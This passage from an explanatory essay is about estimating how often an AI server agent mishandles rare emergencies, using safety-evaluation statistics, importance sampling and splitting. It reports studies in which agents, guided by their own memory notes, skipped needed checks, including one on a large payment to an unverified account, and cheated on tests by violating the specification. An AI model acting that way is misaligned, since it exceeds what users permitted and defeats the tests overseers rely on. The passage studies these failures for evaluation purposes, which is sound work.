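Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so 30% is probably higher than it would be in normal use. But a long deployment involves many summaries. With Chen's most generous limit, 300 words, rules survived 88% of the time. If each summary independently kept a rule with that probability, the rule would have a 32% chance of surviving nine summaries, about the number the server agent would need in seven weeks. The real chance may be higher, because a rule that survives one summary is probably prominent enough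 to survive the next.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In Chen's experiment, rules in the system prompt were not lost because the software did not summarise that part of the context window. A developer can put the server agent's emergency rules there in advance, but not a fact that the agent learns in week three, such as which disk holds the only copy of a customer's data.

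### Habits from routine work

The behavior closest to complacency appears in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a study of frontier models. An agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it got one of 300 high-stakes tasks, each containing a problem it should have checked or raised with the user. One task was a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

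Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. This was partly because 93% of the notes gave the agent broader permission than the user had given. But the agents also skipped checks in 10–60% of runs when they had the original transcript instead of a note, so they were applying the user's words too broadly themselves.

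The history in this experiment was one short chore, so its length can't explain the result. Routine alone can't explain it either, because the user had asked for fewer questions. A second experiment comes closer to testing routine. Over ten sessions, Liang and colleagues had agents handle outdated software tests. The right repair was to change the test, but nobody told the agents to do so. The agents then faced coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by violating the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of these tasks without its notes from the earlier sessions and in 74% with them. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

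The server agent could pick up a similar habit. If it has correctly dismissed 50 harmless disk warnings, its notes may lead it to dismiss a 51st that signals a real problem.

Models can also copy their own mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B up to 400 records, one at a time, and had it keep a running count. When Serval added 10 to one count in the model's history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. An exact reminder before each record corrected the count within two steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found more generally that models make more errors after seeing their own past ones, and that keeping only recent turns in view reduces the problem. According to Serval, earlier research found that letting models reason before they answer removes this effect.

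### Noticing repeats over 400 steps

Serval's experiment also included a task that resembles a long watch. Besides keeping count, the model had to report any record whose code had appeared before. These repeats occurred in about 5% of steps. The chance that the model made its first error in recognizing repeats was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% per step afterwards. Without added text, the model never miscounted, and its errors in adding numbers and copying codes did not clearly increase.

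The simplest explanation for this result is that the task got harder as the number of codes to remember grew, although it resembles a vigilance decrement. The model was no worse at recognising recent codes in the second half of the run, when it missed 4 of 100 repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier, compared with 7 of 120 in the first half. The additional misses involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only come up later in the run. The model also raised more false alarms, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740, whereas people on a long watch usually raise fewer.

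### Why the results can all be true

These experiments changed different things and asked the agents to do different things.

| Study | What changed | Longest history | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Number of completed tasks | 20 tasks | Refuse a harmful request | More safe responses |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Amount of padding | 200,000 tokens in most tests | Complete or refuse a task | Worse performance, and refusals that rose or fell |
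| Takehi and colleagues | Use of tools | One request with several tool calls | Refuse a harmful request | Fewer refusals |
| Shen and colleagues | Length of history and repetition of the rule | About 6,000 tokens | Follow an earlier rule | More violations when the rule was far back |
| Chen | Summary of the history | One summary | Follow an earlier rule | More violations if the summary dropped the rule |
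| Liang and colleagues | Memory of earlier chores | Ten sessions | Check before acting | Fewer checks |

An agent could become safer during its first few tasks, as in SODA, and then less safe as its context window fills or a summary omits a rule. This may also depend on the model, since some effects differed greatly between models.

Almost all of these studies also don't test whether the agent notices an emergency in the first place. A request to disable carbon monoxide detectors states the harmful action in the newest message, whereas a failing disk may be one line in a report, and nobody has asked the agent about it. Serval's model had to notice an event, but its instructions named that event. Engländer and colleagues planted solutions that the agent had no reason to expect, but these did not follow weeks of routine work.

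Tests of long hostile conversations also tell us little about whether routine work makes agents less careful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that the share of safe responses fell from 85–100% to 15–44% over 101 turns, but a simulated user was pressing for harmful help throughout.

None of these experiments places an unannounced emergency after a long quiet stretch. In the server example, a fresh agent was assumed to mishandle 0.5% of emergencies and an experienced one 2%, but the real difference could be larger, smaller or reversed.

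### Separating length, routine and rarity

A long quiet stretch combines a lot of text, many completed tasks and few emergencies. A developer could vary each of these separately, along with how far back the instructions are.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20,000 tokens of history | 200,000 tokens |
| Routine | 20 completed checks | 200 completed checks |
| Rarity | A real fault in one earlier check in ten | No earlier faults |
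| Distance | Instructions repeated just before the emergency | Instructions only at the start |

The amount of text and the number of routine checks normally rise together, but the developer can separate them by changing the size of the reports. For example, 200 checks with 100-token reports and 20 checks with 1,000-token reports both produce 20,000 tokens. The report containing the emergency should be the same in every run, because a warning is harder to find in a longer report. The earlier faults should differ from the final emergency, or the agent will have practised the correct response.

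The four factors give 16 combinations. Running each combination 500 times gives 8,000 runs, which each factor divides into two groups of 4,000, the same group size as in the earlier comparison of fresh and experienced agents. The 500 runs for each combination should come from at least 25 separate histories, since restarts from the same history are not independent.

The same histories should also lead to three other endings: a harmless event that resembles the emergency, an ordinary task of similar difficulty and a harmful request. Comparing the endings would help explain any rise in missed emergencies:

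- If the agent misses more emergencies when they are rare but also raises fewer false alarms, it has probably adopted a stricter criterion, as people do.
- If a longer history makes the agent worse at ordinary tasks too, the problem is a general loss of ability.
- If repeating the instructions prevents the misses, the agent was losing track of its instructions.
- If more completed checks lead to more refusals of harmful requests but also more missed emergencies, routine work is making the agent more passive.

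A history of 200,000 tokens fits in many current context windows, so this test would not show how summarizing the history affects the agent. To test that, the developer could summarize the longest histories and compare how the agent performs with the full text, the summary alone, and the summary with the emergency instructions restored.

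## How much does a record without failures prove?

If the server agent handles every emergency in a test correctly, its observed failure rate is zero. Its true rate is probably higher, because an agent that fails occasionally can still complete a test without a mistake. How much higher it could be depends mainly on the number of emergencies in the test.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the agent mishandles an emergency. If the emergencies are independent trials, so that failing one makes failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

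(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, provided they had more than 30 patients.

To show that the server agent mishandles at most 2% of emergencies, a developer needs 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 emergencies without a failure. Staging them takes 150 runs. The table shows how long it would take for that many to occur on their own.

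| Upper bound on mishandled emergencies | Emergencies without failure | Waiting time for one agent | Waiting time for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 7,500 days | 7.5 days |
| 0.5% | 600 | 30,000 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 7,300 (one failure a year in the fleet) | 21,900 | 1,095,000 days | 3 years |

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the rate is below the 2% bound, but that chance also depends on what the developer knew about the agent before the test.

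Even a good agent, one that mishandles only 0.5% of emergencies, has a 53% chance of failing at least once in 150. A test with one failure needs nearly 240 emergencies to support the 2% bound.

The bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate was lower, which gave a 5.3% chance, so the cautious bound had made the danger look smaller. Operators could make the same mistake if they used an upper bound on the server agent's false-alarm rate to decide whether an alarm was worth investigating.

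### Why count emergencies?

A developer could describe the same 150 emergencies as 15 million actions with no failures, and report a failure rate below 1 in 5 million actions. That sounds far more impressive than a rate below 2% per emergency, but it rests on the same evidence and applies only while emergencies stay equally rare. If a software update makes emergencies twice as common, the failure rate per action doubles even if the agent handles each emergency as well as before.

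Counting actions also makes a small test look large. One million actions without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate per action. But those actions contain only ten emergencies on average, and ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in emergencies. A month without emergencies provides no direct evidence about how the agent handles them. It does provide evidence about false alarms, since the agent could raise one at any routine action.

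The steps within an emergency aren't independent trials either. If the agent decides early on that a failing disk is healthy, its next 50 actions will probably follow from that mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial has to start again with no shared state. Two emergencies in one long run of the server agent therefore count as less than two trials, because the agent carries its notes from one to the other and may be more alert after the first.

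### Repeating one scenario or testing many

If an agent always mishandles 2% of emergency scenarios and handles the rest correctly, a developer who picks one scenario at random and runs it 150 times has a 98% chance of seeing a perfect record. With 150 different scenarios run once each, the chance falls to 4.8%. The agent's average failure rate is the same in both tests, but only the varied test supports the 2% bound, because repeating one scenario shows only how reliably the agent handles that scenario.

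Most tests fall somewhere in between. Kaur uses a standard correction for them:

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.1, 150 runs (ten for each of 15 scenarios) provide about as much information as 79 independent trials, which raises the upper bound from 2% to 3.8%. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as 27 trials, and the bound is 11%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

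The formula also applies to trials that share a history. The staged test of the server agent spreads 4,000 emergencies over 20 simulated companies, 200 per company. Even a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes within the same company would mean they provide only as much evidence as about 1,340 independent trials.

Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, covers 328 harmful prompts with five responses to each. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four prompts, so the failure rate per prompt was 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

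A few failures can help when a developer doesn't know how strongly results are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence in a bound on self-driving software's failure rate can eventually approach 100% if the record contains some failures. One plausible reason is that isolated failures show that the trials don't all succeed or fail together.

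### How far a clean test should change beliefs

A developer may want to know more than whether a clean test would be surprising at a 2% failure rate. Perhaps the choice is between two possibilities: the agent fails at a worrying rate *p*, or at a lower, acceptable rate *rp*. The chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n* in the worrying case and (1 − *rp*)^*n* in the acceptable one. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which a clean test should multiply the odds that the agent has the worrying rate. For small rates, this factor is about *e*^(−*np*(1 − *r*)). Kaur sets it equal to a target, *t*, and solves for the number of trials:

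*n* ≈ −ln(*t*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of roughly independent trials, all without a failure.
- *t* is the target factor. With *t* = 0.1, a clean test makes the odds of the worrying rate ten times smaller.
- *p* is the worrying failure rate.
- *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the worrying one, so *r* = 0.5 means half as many failures.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests for testing chatbots. In the next table, *r* = 0.5 and the tester initially considers both rates equally likely.

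| Result of 520 prompts | 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures: factor for the odds of the higher rate | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| No failures: new probability of the higher rate | 7% | 44% |
| One failure: factor for the odds of the higher rate | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| One failure: new probability of the higher rate | 13% | 61% |

A tester may want to know whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, passing all 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower one. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result is weak evidence, because a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of passing every prompt. To make the odds of the higher rate ten times smaller, the tester would need 458 prompts without a failure in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

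The right value of *t* depends on the stakes. Kaur sets it to 1 ÷ (*L* × *O*), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and *O* is the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe server agent would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds are even, *t* is 0.01. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from 1% then takes about 460 staged emergencies without a failure, three times as many as the rule of three requires to bound the rate at 2%. Without staging, the developer would have to watch about 46 million ordinary actions.

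It takes even more runs to show that a new agent fails less often than an old one, because both failure rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. By the same method, detecting a drop from 2% to 1% in the server agent's failure rate would take about 1,800 staged emergencies for each agent.

### When one failure outweighs a clean record

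In the table above, a single failure at 1 in 100 lowers the odds of the higher rate, because one failure is closer to the 2.6 expected in 520 prompts at the lower rate than to the 5.2 expected at the higher rate. At 1 in 1,000, fewer than one failure is expected at either rate, so a single failure is evidence for the higher rate.

For a test of this size, Kaur finds that one failure and a clean record are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 1 in 750. One failure is the stronger evidence when failures are rarer than that, and a clean record is stronger when they are more common. Kaur is correct, but above about 1 in 375 even one failure favours the lower rate, so both results then favour it. For the server agent, too, one failure in 150 staged emergencies would favour a 1% failure rate over 2%, because the expected numbers of failures are 1.5 and 3.

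A failure can still settle whether the agent is capable of the harmful action. Thousands of clean runs couldn't prove that the agent would never delete the last copy of a customer's data, but one deletion that testers can reproduce would disprove it. The trajectory of the failed run may also reveal a cause that the developer can fix. But the fix changes the agent, so the old record may no longer apply.

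### The example of self-driving cars

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

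They also considered more demanding questions and less serious outcomes:

| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

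The bottom row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove safety against fatal crashes by test-driving alone.

Ten years later, driving that distance is feasible. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says this is still too few to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, but the data show large reductions in more common outcomes. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

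Large differences take fewer miles to detect. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison after 7.1 million miles had already found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. Kalra and Paddock's 161 million miles was the distance needed to detect a reduction of only 20%.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read individual crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. This figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

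No deaths were reported during the study period. But by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a fatal crash only show that the rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles, and that upper limit is more than five times the death rate for human drivers. The 64 crashes are much better evidence of safety than the absence of deaths.

Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. Waymo argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles in each group, and that recent miles dominate the total. Similarly, if a company replaces the model behind its server agent every few months, much of any long record may come from agents it no longer uses.

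### Ways to need fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about a car before its first mile. Strigini (2021), a specialist in software reliability, argues that past driving by itself can't provide confidence in a much longer period of future driving, so engineers have to use their earlier evidence too. For example, a fleet of 1,000 server agents would face 150 emergencies in its first eight days, as many as the developer staged in the test.

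Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to include earlier evidence. Instead of giving a probability for every possible failure rate, the developer makes a limited claim, such as being 80% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that claim. To test whether the rate is below 2%, this means assuming an 80% chance that it is exactly 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is just above 2%. After *n* emergencies without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 2% is:

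0.8 × 0.995^*n* ÷ (0.8 × 0.995^*n* + 0.2 × 0.98^*n*)

Confidence reaches 95% after 103 emergencies. A developer who started 90% confident would need only 50, while one who started 50% confident would need 194. A shorter test is therefore enough only if the initial confidence is justified. Success with an earlier model may not justify it, because a new model can fail in new ways. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over from one software version to the next. Some of these methods assume that the new version is an improvement.

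A medical example from Winkler and colleagues shows how much earlier knowledge can change a risk estimate. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see in scans. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But an older agent had caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and when they assumed the new one was probably similar, the upper bound fell to 0.11%. The bound varied considerably with the weight they gave the older figure, but it never exceeded 0.4%.

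Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* that the method can support useful claims, but that some reliability requirements are too strict to verify in practice, even with earlier evidence.

Staged tests reduce the waiting time, and methods such as importance sampling and splitting can also reduce the number of runs. Waymo tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, it avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Staged tests assume that the situations resemble the ones the software will face, and crashes caused by people can't reveal mistakes that only software makes. A test also has to reproduce how often each situation occurs. Thomas (2016) attached the same condition to road tests in *How Many Miles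 of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers.

The developer could also get a more sensitive measure by counting near misses, such as stopping the cleanup job with less than five minutes to spare, as well as lost data. If near misses are ten times as common as failures, about 15 emergencies without a near miss would bound the near-miss rate at 20%. To conclude that failures are below 2%, however, the developer has to assume that the ten-to-one ratio holds for this agent. Waymo's data are a reason to be cautious about such assumptions, because crashes with injuries fell by 96% at intersections but only 48% when one vehicle hit another from behind.

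A test can also provide more evidence per run if it separates safe agents from unsafe ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If safe models failed 85% of the time, a pass would reduce the odds by only a third. Making emergencies harder is therefore useful only if good agents can still handle them. To measure the difference in failure rates, a developer needs a reference agent known to be unsafe and has to assume that the new agent would fail in similar ways.

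## How can very rare failures be estimated without waiting for them?

Developers who stage emergencies don't have to wait for them, but still have to work out how often the failures they see would happen in ordinary use. Some failures are so rare that they don't appear even in a staged test. Importance sampling makes failures common in the test, then weights the results to estimate how often the failures would really happen. Splitting copies the runs that come closest to a failure, so the test reaches a rare outcome in stages. The choice between the two methods depends partly on what makes the failure rare.

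### Rare situations and rare choices

A failure can be rare because the situation that leads to it is rare. The server agent meets one emergency in 100,000 actions, and that frequency depends on disks and backup programs outside the agent.

A failure can also be rare because the agent makes an unusual choice in an ordinary situation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs from the same point can end differently. Suppose the server agent has a 1 in 10 million chance of deleting the wrong folder on any routine action. One agent would do this about once in 14 years, but a fleet of 1,000 would do it about 73 times a year. Staging emergencies would not reveal this failure, because it happens during routine work.

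Most failures involve both kinds of rarity. In the running example, emergencies arise once in 100,000 actions and the agent mishandles 2% of them, so it fails once in 5 million actions. Staging emergencies removes the factor of 100,000, and the developer then needs no more elaborate method. But if the agent mishandled only 1 emergency in 100,000, a test with 5,000 staged emergencies would have a 95% chance of showing no failures. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300,000 staged emergencies without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000.

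### Importance sampling

Let *p* be the true probability distribution of runs and *q* the distribution that the developer uses in the test. The developer draws *N* runs from *q* and calculates:

estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ 1[failure] × *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)

Here *y* is one run, and 1[failure] is 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The run's weight is *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*), so a run that the test makes 25 times as common as it really is has a weight of 1/25.

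For example, the server agent meets an emergency on about 2% of days. A developer could simulate days on which the chance is 50%:

| Type of day | True probability (*p*) | Probability in the test (*q*) | Weight (*p* ÷ *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |
| No emergency | 98% | 50% | 1.96 |

In 10,000 simulated days, the agent meets about 5,000 emergencies and mishandles 100 of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.04 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0004 failures a day, or one every 2,500 days, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Simulating 10,000 days at the true frequencies would produce about four failures and a standard error of 50%. Reducing the error to 10% at those frequencies would take 250,000 days.

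The estimate is right on average as long as *q* gives some probability to every way the agent can fail. This is a reason to keep some days without emergencies in the test, since otherwise the developer would never see the agent delete a folder on a quiet day.

A less obvious problem arises when a type of failure is possible under *q* but too rare. Suppose 99% of emergencies are disk failures, of which the agent mishandles 1%, and the other 1% are empty backups, which it always mishandles. The agent still mishandles about 2% of emergencies overall. But suppose the developer is thinking mainly of disks, and simulates disk failures on half of all days and empty backups on only 1 day in 100,000. Each empty backup then has a weight of 20. In a test of 10,000 days, there is a 90% chance that no empty backup occurs, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value. If one occurs, the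 estimate will usually be more than five times too high.

If no empty backup occurs in the test, the developer won't be able to tell from the results that the test missed this path to failure, since every failure it did produce will have the same small weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage and warns that you can't tell from a sample's weights whether it has missed an important path to failure.

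### How small differences multiply

The weight of a long run is the product of the ratios at every step where *p* and *q* differ:

weight = (*p*₁ ÷ *q*₁) × (*p*₂ ÷ *q*₂) × … × (*p*ₜ ÷ *q*ₜ)

Even small differences between the agent and the test version can make this product useless. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two harmless commands, each with a probability of 50%, and the test version chooses the first 55% of the time. The ratio at each step is either 0.91 or 1.11. The average squared ratio is 0.5² ÷ 0.55 + 0.5² ÷ 0.45 = 1.0101, and the average squared weight of a run is multiplied by this number at every step. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of ordinary runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

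| Choices in each run | One ordinary run is worth |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 weighted runs |
| 100 | 2.7 weighted runs |
| 1,000 | 23,000 weighted runs |
| 2,000 (one day for the server agent) | 540 million weighted runs |

By the end of a day, nearly all runs have weights close to zero and a tiny number have enormous ones, so the estimate depends on whether the developer happens to draw one of the runs with an enormous weight. A real action also contains many tokens, so an altered language model makes many choices per action.

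The remedy is to change as little as possible. In the example with emergencies on half the days, the developer changes only how often emergencies occur and keeps the agent and the rest of the day the same. Each run's weight is then a single ratio, however many actions the run contains.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

Researchers who test self-driving cars have developed this idea furthest. The cars' failures are rare mostly because the situations that cause them are rare, such as another driver cutting in at the wrong moment. A drive involves many vehicles and thousands of small decisions, so changing every vehicle's behaviour would make the weights useless. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that this problem has restricted many test methods to short scenes with few vehicles.

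*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that importance sampling can still work if only a few variables matter to the failure. The tester alters those few and samples the rest as usual. Road crashes fit this condition, since about 91.5% of fatal injuries in American crashes in 2018 occurred in those involving only one or two vehicles. In the paper's simulation, the surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous move.

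Calculating the weights requires the true probability of each move. Feng, Yan and colleagues took these probabilities from recordings of ordinary drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan, using only highway driving in daylight on dry roads. This left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. At every step, a simulated driver chooses each of 33 actions (31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side) as often as real drivers did in that position. In about 20,000 km of simulated traffic, the distributions of speeds and gaps between cars were very similar to those in the recordings, whereas two standard traffic models gave unnatural distributions.

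Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Most moments in traffic contain no danger, and the network learns nothing from them. In one training experiment, they discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was possible soon. Without this filtering, the network learned nothing useful. They also rewarded the network for making the estimate of the crash rate more precise, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

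In the basic experiment, a simulated self-driving car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway.

| | Normal traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for an estimate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The weighted results matched those from normal traffic for the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold. This is because the crashes had unequal weights, and a sample dominated by a few heavily weighted crashes gives less information than the same number of equally weighted ones.

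The number of tests needed also fell on longer drives, from 1.7 million to 1,800 for 25 km trips. Feng, Sun and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic that its software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic.

In one of their failed versions, the network learned only from the traffic it was currently producing. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed strategy.

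### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to choose disturbances in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Lee also describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use this variant to check whether a new server agent has lost an ability the old one had.

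*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures, more efficiently, than an older search technique. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that the search tends to produce crashes no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same types of crash. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search.

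Adaptive stress testing doesn't give the total probability of failure, so it is better suited to finding faults to fix. Suppose the likeliest path to a lost database has a probability of 1 in a million, and 500 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 2 million. The total is 251 in a million, so a developer who reported only the likeliest path's probability would understate the risk 251-fold.

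### Making a language model's rare choices common

When the situation is ordinary and the model's choice is rare, the developer has to alter the model itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, trains a copy of the model with slightly different weights (here, the numbers inside the network). The altered copy often produces the rare output. The researchers can calculate the probability of any text under both versions, so they can find *p* ÷ *q* for everything the copy writes.

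If the original model deletes a folder with a probability of 1 in 10 million and the copy does so 10% of the time, each deletion has a weight of one in a million. 1,000 runs of the copy would produce about 100 deletions, giving an estimate of 100 × 0.000001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10 million, which matches the original model's rate. In practice, the same command can be written in many ways, and the copy has to make all of them more common by a similar factor.

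The training therefore aims to raise a score that indicates progress towards the rare event while keeping the copy's choices close to the original's at every token, so that the weights don't vary too much. The method monitors the effective sample size during training to adjust the balance between these two goals. Too little restraint lets the copy find one easy way to produce the event and neglect the others, while too much keeps the event rare.

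The researchers tested 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was a chosen token, or word fragment, such as "Sorceress" appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens of a text that began "Once upon a time". They picked such simple events so that they could check the answers. The model outputs the chosen token's probability at each step, so they could calculate the true probability of the event without ever seeing the token. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion texts.

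For ten events in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, each with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples on average to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the copy uses far more computation than drawing the samples, but even with training included, the method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling. The gain stayed above 800-fold at stricter accuracy levels.

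The gains were much smaller when the event required several words. The largest gain was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For events that were not very rare, the method was worse than plain sampling. One three-word sequence occurred in about 1 text in 400, and estimating its frequency with the method took 59 times as much work.

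These results come from settings very different from an agent's emergency. Fifty tokens is half the length of one of the server agent's 100-token actions in the earlier example. A harmful action also usually depends on several decisions, so it is more like the three-word events than the single tokens.

A method that does not train a copy of the model had more trouble with the rarest events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a technique that cuts a finished text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version in a way that favours unusual texts, and later corrects for that bias. The researchers used it to study how often TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. The researchers who developed the altered-weights method also tried this technique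 on their single-token events. It worked at moderate frequencies but never produced an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000. A series of small edits to a text can fail to reach a rare event that looks nothing like the starting point.

### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged. It breaks a very rare event into a sequence of steps, each of which is only moderately rare:

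P(failure) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × P(failure given *A*₂)

Suppose there are three copies of a customer's data, and the agent can destroy them only one at a time. *A*₁ is the loss of one copy and *A*₂ is the loss of two. If each loss has a probability of 1 in 100 once the previous one has happened, the probability of losing all three copies is 1 in a million.

1. The developer starts 10,000 runs. In about 100 of them, the agent deletes one copy of the data.
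2. The developer saves those 100 runs at the moment of the deletion and restarts each one 100 times. In about 100 of these 10,000 new runs, the agent deletes a second copy.
3. The developer repeats the procedure from there, and in about 100 runs the agent deletes the last copy.

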